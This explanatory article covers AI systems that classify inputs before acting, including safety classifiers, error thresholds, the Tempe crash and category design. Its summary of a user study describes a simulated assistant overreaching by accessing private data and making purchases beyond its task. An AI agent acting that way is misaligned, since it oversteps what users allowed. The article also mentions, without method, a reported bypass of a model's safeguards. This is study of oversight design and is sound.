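# AI systems that classify a situation before acting: design, testing and oversight

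## What it means to classify before acting

A classify-then-act system is an automated system that assigns each input to a category and then takes the action its designers chose for that category. Examples include spam filters, the controllers that fire a car's side airbags when its sensors indicate a side collision, and the safety filters that AI companies put around their chatbots.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), a standard textbook, calls the simplest kind of system that classifies before acting a simple reflex agent. In its example, a program driving a car processes the camera picture until it arrives at the description "the car in front is braking", and a rule links that description to the action "start braking". The alternative is a table listing the right action for every possible input, which Russell and Norvig estimate would need about 35^100 entries for chess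 alone. With the description, one rule covers every picture of a braking car.

Let X be the set of possible inputs, K the set of categories and A the set of actions. The classifier is a function c from X to K, and the rule is a function r from K to A. Given an input x, the system takes the action r(c(x)). The rule receives only the category, so two inputs in the same category get the same action, however different they are in other ways.

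The contrasting design goes from X to A without first producing K. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls a car "end-to-end" when the whole path from sensor input to driving command is a single learning task. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes an early case, the ALVINN vehicle of 1989. Its small neural network took in a coarse camera image and laser range readings, passed them through 29 intermediate units and produced a steering direction. It had no separate stage for recognising objects or planning a path.

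Anyone can describe an end-to-end system as a two-step one by naming the categories after the actions ("pictures that call for a left turn"). A workable way to exclude such systems is to require that the category exist somewhere in the system as a value that a person or another program can read, and that an engineer be able to change the action attached to it without changing the classifier.

### A thermostat, a spam filter and a chat model

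The spam filter passes easily. It gives each message a score, treats messages above a certain score as spam, and deletes them. The owner can have spam moved to a junk folder instead by changing one setting, without changing the classifier.

A thermostat also passes, though it is very simple. The temperature is the score, the dial sets the threshold, "too cold" is the category and switching on the heating is the action. Someone could change the action but keep the category by wiring the switch to an alarm instead of a boiler. A thermostat can also misclassify, since one that hangs in direct sun will leave a cold room unheated. It is an old question whether "too cold" is in the device or only in the description of it. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He considered ascribing beliefs to a machine legitimate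 when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He added that it is most straightforward for machines whose structure is known, and most useful for those whose structure is mostly unknown. The same applies to ascribing categories, which is unnecessary for understanding a thermostat.

A chat model that reads a request and answers it in one pass, with no separate filter around it, is the opposite case. Its training may well have used categories. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the older method of safety training as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model should fully comply with a safe prompt and refuse an unsafe one. But these categories are part of the training. The finished model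 produces text, and no component outputs the label "unsafe" along the way.

The label may still exist in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports separate internal signals for whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it, in three open chat models with seven to eight billion parameters each. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, the harmfulness signal usually still marked it as harmless. The researchers also followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm, then artificially strengthened one signal or the other. Strengthening the harmfulness signal pushed the models towards answering yes, while strengthening the refusal signal left the answer at no.

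This looks a good deal like a classifier followed by a rule, in models that nobody built that way. But the evidence comes from three fairly small models, and operators can't necessarily use a signal that researchers can find. An operator who wants harmful requests to go to a human reviewer has no setting to change. Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness signal into a stand-alone detector, which did about as well as a dedicated safety classifier, or better, in their tests. A system with such a detector counts as classifying before acting, because an operator can read the category and attach a rule to it.

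Newer training methods make it harder to say whether a model classifies before it acts. Yuan and colleagues replaced the binary decision with a reward equal to helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1 on the model's answer rather than the request. An answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. Yet an earlier stage of the same training teaches the model to pick one of three response modes (a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out restricted detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives), and picking a mode is at least close to picking a category. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer come even closer to classifying. Yuan and colleagues print reasoning from OpenAI's o3 in which the model identifies a request as disallowed and refuses for that reason.

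The one-pass model often behaves like a classify-then-act system and may be one internally, but it fails the test of the replaceable rule.

A system clearly classifies before acting when it has a separate classifier around the model. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for software developers who use its Claude models, describes such a system. When a safety classifier stops a request, the response usually names a category, such as "cyber" for possible help with cyberattacks or "bio" for possible biological harm. By default, the category determines whether the request goes to another Claude model that Anthropic recommends for that category or the refusal stands. Developers can also name other substitute models without affecting the classifier.

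### What a system can classify

A classifier's input can be more than a single message. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor both users' requests and the model's output, and a refusal can arrive partway through an answer. Other classifiers take a whole exchange as input, since a series of questions can reveal a pattern that no single question does. By the time the pattern is visible, however, the system has already answered the earlier questions.

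A physical scene is harder to classify in one respect, because a self-driving car cannot wait long for more evidence. The scene keeps changing, and doing nothing is also an action.

Some systems classify their own actions before taking them. A program that operates a computer for someone might classify its next command as reversible or irreversible, and stop for approval if it is irreversible. The classifier has the full planned action, but the category depends on consequences that have not happened yet.

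Some systems also classify people, for example as minors or adults, or as citizens or foreigners. The message a system receives may contain little or nothing that shows which category applies. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the company had to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic knew the legal category and the action required, but it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. General access to Fable 5 returned only on July 1, almost three weeks later.

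### Scores, thresholds and the table of errors

Most classifiers do not produce a category directly. They produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and the designers choose a threshold above which an input counts as a member of the category. Suppose that a chat service receives 1,000 requests, that 20 of them are truly harmful, and that its classifier flags every request scoring above 0.8:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
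|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Truly harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The 49 harmless requests that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the two harmful ones it let through are false negatives. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

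So nearly three out of four flagged requests were harmless, even though the classifier flagged only 5% of the harmless requests (49 of 980). A user who complains about the filter and a company that defends it can both have their numbers right. Overall accuracy doesn't settle the dispute, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time, compared with 94.9% for this one.

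The reason is the base rate, the share of all inputs that belong to the category, which is 2% in this example. If the base rate rises to 20%, the same classifier catches 180 of 200 harmful requests and wrongly flags 40 of 800 harmless ones, so precision rises to 82%. If the base rate falls to one request in 1,000, precision drops below 2%, with about 50 false alarms for at most one catch. Precision measured on one stream of inputs is therefore a poor guide to precision on another, unless the base rates are similar.

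Raw counts also need careful interpretation. Anthropic charges customers for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has produced any output. It limits these charges to three categories in which it measured "low volumes of false positives" as of September 2026. A low volume may mean that the classifier rarely errs on harmless requests, or that few harmless requests come near those categories.

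Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 might let the classifier catch one of the two harmful requests it missed, but also make it flag another 60 harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the requests that score 0.7 turn out to be harmful. A classifier can rank every harmful request above every harmless one and still be badly calibrated, for example because all its scores are twice as high as they should be. This hardly matters for a fixed threshold that someone found by trial and error, but it matters a great deal once somebody reads the score as a probability and weighs it against the consequences of an error. Training data is a common cause of poor calibration. Harmful examples are rare,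 so developers often train on a set that is half harmful and half harmless. The scores are then far too high for real traffic unless someone corrects for the true base rate.

### Why designers separate the steps, and what can go wrong

The usual argument for the split is that it helps engineers locate faults. If a car built from separate modules misbehaves, they can check whether it failed to detect the cyclist or detected the cyclist and planned badly. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* lists this as an advantage of modular designs, and Kapse, in a review of earlier work, adds that engineers can update or replace the methods inside one module without extensive changes elsewhere. They can also add safeguards without changing a module's inner workings. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the example of hard-coded emergency rules on top of a planning module. Testing is easier too, because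 a team can fill in a table like the one above with only the classifier and labelled inputs, without driving a car.

The separation can go far enough that two AI systems share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic says this is true of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the safeguards are much stronger on Fable 5. The export controls had followed a report of a way around those safeguards. Anthropic responded by training an improved classifier within about two weeks. By its own figures, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so reducing missed misuse again meant more false alarms. The classifiers are smaller AI systems than the model they guard, which makes it practical to run them on every request.

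The main worry about this design is that when the classifier makes an error, the system takes an action that would be right for a different situation. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, which leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. This can happen even if the car's planning module works correctly. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* similarly describes a fatal Tesla crash in which the perception module misclassified a white trailer as sky, and the error passed down through the rest of the system.

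The bare design can't catch such a mistake, because the rule receives only the category. It treats a request that scores 0.81 the same as one that scores 0.99. Russell and Norvig attribute this rigidity to the designer of a reflex agent having worked out the correct action in advance. They compare the reflex agent with one that considers the results of its possible actions at the time. If it starts to rain, that agent can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work, and its behaviour adjusts, whereas the designer of the reflex agent has to rewrite many rules.

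End-to-end systems can also make recognition errors. ALVINN could mistake a shadow for the edge of the road as easily as any other system, but it would leave no "road edge" label for an engineer to find and correct afterwards.

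## What makes a set of categories fit for action

A classify-then-act system treats everything in one category alike, so it makes sense to group two inputs together if the same action suits both. A car should brake for both a child and an adult on a crossing, so software that can only brake or drive on loses nothing by calling both "pedestrian". Similarly, a spam filter that deletes all spam doesn't need separate categories for lottery fraud and fake invoices.

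The right categories depend on the available actions. If engineers let a self-driving car sound its horn instead of braking, they may need to split "pedestrian" into adults and toddlers, because a toddler may not move out of the way when an adult would.

The principle also assumes that the categories cover every input, that no input falls into two of them, that the system can tell them apart from what it observes, and that each calls for a single action. Real sets of categories fall short on all of these, sometimes harmlessly.

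### What a coarse category costs

Suppose that a car's software labels some things on the road "unknown object", and that 10% of them are people and 90% are plastic bags. Braking for a bag does 1 unit of harm (a jolt, and some risk from the car behind), and hitting a person does 1,000. Braking for a person and driving over a bag do no harm.

Suppose 90% of the objects a car labels "unknown" are plastic bags and 10% are people, and that braking for a bag counts as a loss of 1 and hitting a person as a loss of 1,000. If the car always brakes for unknown objects, its average loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it always drives on, its average loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so braking is clearly better when the car has only the label to go on. A car that could tell people from bags would brake only for people and have no loss. The coarse category therefore adds an average loss of 0.9 per object, which is also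 the most that a perfect detector of plastic bags could be worth.

A new category helps only if it changes what the car does for some inputs, and many finer distinctions do not. Suppose engineers split the unknown objects into two equal groups, large ones (15% people) and small ones (5% people). Braking is still the better action for both, so the average loss stays at 0.9.

The general result needs little notation. Let S be the true situation (person or bag) and C(a, S) the cost of taking action a in it. Someone who has the full input x picks the action with the lowest expected cost given x, and someone who has only the category c(x) picks the action with the lowest expected cost given c(x). Averaged over all inputs,

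E[ min over a of E(C(a, S) | x) ] ≤ E[ min over a of E(C(a, S) | c(x)) ].

Acting on the full input never does worse than acting on the label, because anyone with the full input can work out the label and follow any policy based on it, as well as policies that the label alone doesn't permit. The two approaches do equally well when each category has one action that is best for every input in it, which is the same-action principle.

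The result applies when the designer knows the probabilities and costs, but designers seldom do. Suppose the car gets a detector that recognises every bag but mistakes one person in 100 for a bag, and engineers trust it and let the car drive on whenever the label is "bag". The average cost is now 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1, slightly more than the 0.9 for braking at everything. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a designer who knew the error rate would keep braking. About 0.11% of the objects labelled "bag" are people, and at these costs even that is too many to justify driving on.

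Finer categories also leave less evidence for each one. If engineers sort recordings of 10,000 unknown objects into 500 kinds, they have about 20 of each. If 5% of the objects of one kind are people, a sample of 20 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no people, and that kind will then look safe to drive over. A coarser category can be the better choice when there is too little data to separate the cases it pools.

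### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software did in the last seconds before the crash.

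The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal associated with its category. For a vehicle in a lane, for instance, the goal was to move along that lane. "Other" had no goal, so the software treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's category changed, the software stopped using its positions from before the change.

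| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
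| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was crossing the road throughout, but each time the software changed her label, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. When the label stayed the same, the software relied on the goal it assigned to that label and expected her to travel along the neighbouring lane as a car or a cyclist would. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

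The software had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It had a "pedestrian" label but never applied it to her, and the NTSB found that the design made no provision for jaywalkers. The software assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

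The wrong labels alone need not have been fatal. The car's laser sensor had detected her about four seconds before the software recognised an emergency, and her successive positions would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane, whatever the label. The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and a simple calculation from Uber's limits on automatic braking suggests it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet.

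By the time the software recognised the danger, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than those limits allowed. Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

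The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking at her phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. The categories were one of several faults in a system that relied on the operator to catch its mistakes.

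Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber made this claim already knowing the details of the accident.

Most sets of categories include a residual class such as "other", which makes the set complete on paper. But its members have nothing in common except that they fit nowhere else, so there is little reason to expect one action to suit them all. Uber's software treated them all like traffic cones, which are harmless as long as they stand beside the lane. A better default accounts for everything likely to end up in the class and how bad each mistake would be. In the plastic-bag example, braking is right although nine objects in ten are bags. Even a well-chosen default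 helps only if the classifier puts inputs in the class, and it can instead give a confident wrong label to inputs unlike the training data.

### Requests that look the same

Better sensors or more training might have separated a pedestrian from a vehicle. In other cases, nothing in the input distinguishes the categories. Biology has many such cases because much of its knowledge is dual-use, meaning people can use it for good or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work to isolate the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash.

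A vaccine researcher and someone planning a weapon can send the same request, word for word. A classifier that reads only the text has to put both in the same category. People who intend harm also have reason to copy the researcher's wording, and Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors know how to do this.

Information about the sender can help a system choose the right action when further analysis of the text would not. Suppose that refusing a legitimate researcher does 1 unit of harm and helping an attacker does 100,000. If one in 10,000 senders of a certain request is an attacker, answering does 10 units of harm on average and refusing does about 1, so the system should refuse. If only one in a million verified researchers is an attacker, answering them does 0.1 units on average, so the system should answer. The text is the same in both cases, but the best action changes because the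 input now includes the sender's verified status.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, introduced in 2026, applies this idea. Qualifying life-science professionals get Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biological work. When anyone else asks Fable 5 about virology, toxicology or molecular design, Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers instead. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again share one model, and that only participants in trusted access programs can use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards suit work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic also restricts that newer model to organisations it has vetted.

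How much an identity check adds depends on what it covers. In a 2025 description of its safeguards, Anthropic said it manually vetted the users it exempted from its classifiers, looking at the legitimacy of their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. Information security matters because someone using a stolen account benefits from the checks its owner passed. Checking organisations probably disadvantages honest researchers who don't belong to one.

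A verified scientist can still mean harm. According to Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments*, Anthropic recently disclosed that it had flagged and stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. A Reuters report, published in Business Standard as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, says more cautiously that the company found examples where its systems "could have been used" towards developing such weapons, and that the claim met some scepticism. If Engadget's account is right, verification lowers the probability of harm but doesn't eliminate it, so the permissive category still needs monitoring.

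A block is also weak evidence of guilt, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that encountering one does not by itself indicate a violation. This follows from the same-action principle. "Requests to block" can reasonably include requests from many innocent people when a block does them little harm. Suspending an account harms them more, so "users to suspend" has to be a different and much narrower category.

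### Topic, intent or consequence

Designers can sort requests by what they are about, by what the person wants, or by what would happen if the system went ahead.

A topic such as biology is easy to recognise from text, but requests on the same topic may need quite different actions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries, including questions about lab results and school biology as well as work on pathogens. After the company changed which queries it blocked in August 2026, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own tests, so most of the earlier fallbacks had concerned material that Anthropic no longer saw a need to block.

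People often care most about intent, which would distinguish the vaccine from the weapon. But a system usually has to infer intent from words the requester chose.

Categories based on consequences work best for systems that act, such as an AI agent that handles someone's email and payments. Software can recognise that an action will delete a file or spend money before the action happens, whatever the user intended. People without technical training can also write rules about consequences, at least in theory.

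Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

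One group of 34 participants approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, an AI model had reviewed each action in light of the user's task. It let eight actions through and passed ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

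The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action and 54% in the group with the AI reviewer. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer group, but only the larger difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most required actions. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

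This is partly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically.

Because the categories were coarse, "ask" was a reasonable choice for some rules. "Spend money" covered both an airport ride the user had requested and a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for, so "allow" would have let the pass through and "never" would have blocked the ride. The user's task distinguished the two purchases, but the four categories didn't include it, although the AI reviewer received it as an input. Yan suggests narrower rules, based for example on the recipient or the amount.

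But this can't be the whole explanation. Every action in the category of private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without blocking anything acceptable. Yet only 10 of 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They did not know which cases would come up that day. A rule-writer has to predict what will fall into a category to judge whether one rule suits all of it, and a cautious person may decline to make that prediction.

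The experiment does not establish why people with rules approved more when asked. They saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so the approval rates being compared come from somewhat different sets of decisions. Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone. The gap was similar in the original random sample, but that sample included only 16 people with rules. No participant risked losing real money or files.

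### Gaps, overlaps and disagreement between labellers

Five of the 18 actions fit none of the four categories, and they ran automatically in the experiment. This did no damage because the tasks required all five. An overreach action outside the categories would also have run without anyone's approval. The working software that Yan built alongside the study asks the user when no rule covers an action, which is a safer default.

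That software also lets an action carry several labels and applies the strictest rule that matches. For example, reading a bank record changes nothing, but the data are sensitive, so two rules may apply. Categories can overlap as long as the designer decides in advance which one takes precedence.

The software's harder problem is that it labels tools without information about what the agent asks them to do on a particular occasion. Its classifier, a language model with written instructions, labels each tool the agent might use from the tool's name, description and input format. A tool with many purposes therefore gets the same labels for a harmless call and a dangerous one. In a simulation with "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and it stopped 4% of those it should have let through.

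To measure such errors, Yan needed correct labels, so three people independently labelled 120 tools. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.88 for the type of action. This means they disagreed about 12% as much as they would have by labelling at random. That is high agreement, but the labellers worked from the tools' descriptions and never ran the tools, so they could all agree on a wrong label if a description was misleading.

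The classifier did less well. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine its instructions, its full set of action labels matched the human set for 69%, and its main label matched for 90%. When it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels for five of them varied between runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed.

Labellers may disagree because the definitions are loose, in which case rewriting them helps. They may also disagree because the wording of a general term leaves some cases unsettled, which lawyers call open texture. Another round of definitions may then only move the dispute elsewhere. How much either kind of disagreement matters depends on the actions. If one labeller calls a tool "create" and another calls it "modify", and the user's rule for both is "ask", the system will ask either way. But if they disagree about whether a tool is "read"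 or "delete", someone may lose their files.

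## Where to set the threshold when errors differ in cost

After choosing the categories, designers have to decide how strong the evidence must be before the system acts. Suppose a system can either block a request or answer it, and let p be the probability that the request is harmful. Blocking a harmless request (a false positive) costs c_FP, answering a harmful one (a false negative) costs c_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing.

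Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Answering is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The threshold for blocking a request is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is a 50% probability of harm. If a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 10,000, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, so the system should block even a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

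Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule and points out that it can be right to act as if the less probable category were true. His example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns it 2%. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should then refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A single threshold makes sense only if the stakes are similar for all inputs.

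The threshold depends only on how much worse each error is than the correct decision, so we can assume that correct decisions have zero cost even though answering a harmless request has value. c_FP is how much worse it is to block a harmless request than to answer it, and c_FN is how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to block it.

### Why a cheap fallback means more false positives

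Suppose the system sends flagged requests to a slightly less capable model instead of refusing them. The harm from a false positive then falls from 1 to 0.2, so the threshold falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50,000.

If a request has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being harmful, the expected harm from answering it is 10,000/20,000 = 0.5. The expected harm from refusing it is about 1, so the old system was right to answer. Sending it to the weaker model lowers the expected harm to about 0.2, so the new system is right to divert it. The new system produces more false positives than the old one but does less harm overall, so a rising count of false positives is poor evidence that a filter has got worse.

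Anthropic made a similar argument when it launched Fable 5, calling an answer from its fallback model "a far better experience than an outright refusal". It also made the switch cheaper for developers. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), developers at launch paid nothing for the input of a request that a classifier blocked before any output. If they retried on Opus 4.8, they paid 10% of its usual input price for the text it had to process again, instead of the 125% or 200% that switching models normally costs.

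A fallback can also reduce the benefit of diverting a harmful request, because the weaker model may give an attacker some help. If its answers do a tenth as much harm as the main model's, diverting a harmful request saves 9,000 instead of 10,000, and the threshold rises slightly, to about 1 in 45,000. If they do half as much harm, it rises to about 1 in 25,000.

### When harmful requests are rare

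Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, so it catches 95 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless ones (0.0005 × 9,999,900). Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flagged requests are harmful, a precision of under 2%.

More than 98% of the people it stops have done nothing wrong. But at costs of 1 and 10,000, it is far better than having no classifier:

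| Policy | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests answered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Use the classifier | 5,000 | 5 | 55,000 |
| Block everything | 9,999,900 | 0 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier may even be too lenient. Across all flagged requests, 1.9% are harmful, but the rule applies to the least suspicious request that the system still blocks. The designers should keep lowering the threshold as long as each additional harmful request caught adds fewer than 10,000 false positives.

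In this example, an average request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, and the threshold is about 1 in 10,000. A request reaches the threshold when the evidence makes harm about ten times as likely as average. With the lower-cost fallback, twice as likely is enough. If a false negative cost 100,000, an average request would reach the threshold, and the system would block everything except requests that looked safer than average.

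If engineers train the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, its scores may be far higher than the true probabilities of harm. Elkan proves a formula for correcting such scores to the true base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.1%, and the 0.01% threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.91. A filter that blocks everything above 0.91 therefore blocks requests that are 99.9% likely to be harmless, even though a cutoff of 0.91 seems close to certainty.

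### Fixing one error rate instead

Designers can also set the threshold without estimating how much harm each kind of error does. They limit the rate of one error and make the other as rare as they can within that limit. This is called Neyman-Pearson classification, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the idea for hypothesis testing in the 1930s.

Let L(x) be the likelihood ratio of a request x, meaning how much more often x occurs among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If the ceiling is on false positives, the best rule blocks x when L(x) exceeds a constant k, and the designers lower k until the false-positive rate reaches the ceiling. The cost rule has the same form. With a base rate of π, it blocks x when

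L(x) > (c_FP / c_FN) × (1 − π) / π.

So the two methods rank requests identically and differ only in where they set the threshold. The Neyman-Pearson method requires neither the costs nor the base rate, so it is preferable when people can't agree on the costs or when a few attackers can change the base rate sharply. It also suits a service with a hard limit on one type of error. If human reviewers can read 5,000 false alarms a day out of 10 million requests, the false-positive rate can't exceed 0.05%, whatever the costs are.

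The drawback is that a fixed ceiling on one kind of error can lead to far too many of the other. Suppose a company insists on 99% recall, which means missing at most 1% of harmful requests, and that going from 95% to 99% catches four more harmful requests a day but adds 45,000 false positives. That is 11,250 false positives for each extra catch, which is too many if a miss is only 10,000 times as bad as a false positive. A ceiling on false positives can instead lead to too many misses. If harmful requests rose from 100 to 10,000 a day, a lower threshold would catch many more of them for each added false positive, but the company couldn't lower it without exceeding the ceiling.

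It is also hard to verify that a classifier stays below a maximum miss rate. If it misses one of 100 known harmful requests, its true miss rate could plausibly be above 5%, even if those requests are representative.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers to launch sooner, and planned to improve their precision later. This is closer to limiting misses and accepting the resulting false positives than to weighing one error against the other.

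### What the cost rule assumes

The rule works only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, including the very low ones, which are the hardest to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests with a certain score are harmful, someone would have to label about 30,000 of them and find no harmful ones. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple classifier, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking inputs correctly. For such classifiers, he recommends finding the threshold by experiment. When harms are very rare, that experiment also needs a lot of labelled data.

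His base-rate formula also assumes that harmful training examples resemble the harmful requests in real traffic, and likewise for harmless ones. Companies have good reasons to break this assumption. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on added attacks generated by automated testers, and gave extra weight to long tasks by AI agents because these enable widespread abuse. That probably helps the classifiers catch the attacks the company fears most, but it makes their scores harder to read as probabilities.

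The harm done by each kind of error is even less certain. The harm from a miss depends on what the person could have done without the model. After the bypass report that led to Fable 5's suspension in June, Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many of them could identify the same software vulnerabilities. By that account, the misses in the report did little additional harm. A miss would do more harm if it gave a weapons programme something it could not get elsewhere.

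Suppose a miss is equally likely to cost 1,000 or 100,000 times as much as a false alarm. The thresholds for these two costs are about 0.1% and 0.001%. The expected cost is 50,500 times that of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 0.002%, close to the more cautious of the two. Evidence that the worst case is possible therefore moves the threshold much further than evidence that the mild case is possible.

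Adding up the harms raises a separate problem, because they fall on different people. False positives harm users, while most victims of a missed attack have probably never used the service. Some moral philosophers deny that small harms to many people can together outweigh a grave harm to one. If they are right, avoiding diverted homework questions, however many, could not justify letting through a request that gets someone killed. One reply is that people accept such trades all the time, for example by driving to work. A false positive can also do serious harm, for example by blocking a question from a doctor with a patient waiting.

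The sum also doesn't account for how false positives are distributed among users. Blocking 5,000 people once adds as much to it as blocking 50 people 100 times. The 50 may be unable to do their jobs with the system at all, and a biologist is far more likely than an accountant to be one of them. Designers could increase c_FP with each time a user has already been blocked, but a classifier that looks at one request at a time has no record of earlier blocks.

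The rule works least well when the harm could be catastrophic. Expected value is a good guide when gains and losses average out over many decisions, as they do for a bank with millions of card payments, but the harm from a pandemic doesn't average out. The threshold also comes to depend on a number that nobody could have measured. If someone judges a miss to be a billion times worse than a false alarm, the threshold falls to about one in a billion and the system blocks practically everything.

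One response is to limit the probability of catastrophe directly. Suppose each miss has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe. The classifier in the example misses five harmful requests a day, or 1,825 a year, so the risk of catastrophe is about 0.18% a year. A company that accepts at most 0.01% a year can allow about 100 misses a year, which requires a recall of 99.7%. This is a Neyman-Pearson ceiling derived from the company's risk limit, although the one-in-a-million figure is again a guess.

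A defender of expected values can answer that a strict limit only hides the harm it causes. Stricter blocking also slows down people who work on vaccines, and a delayed vaccine could be a catastrophe too. This objection seems right, so a company with a strict limit still has to examine the harm the limit causes, but the objection doesn't make the probabilities any easier to estimate.

### Fable 5 from June to September 2026

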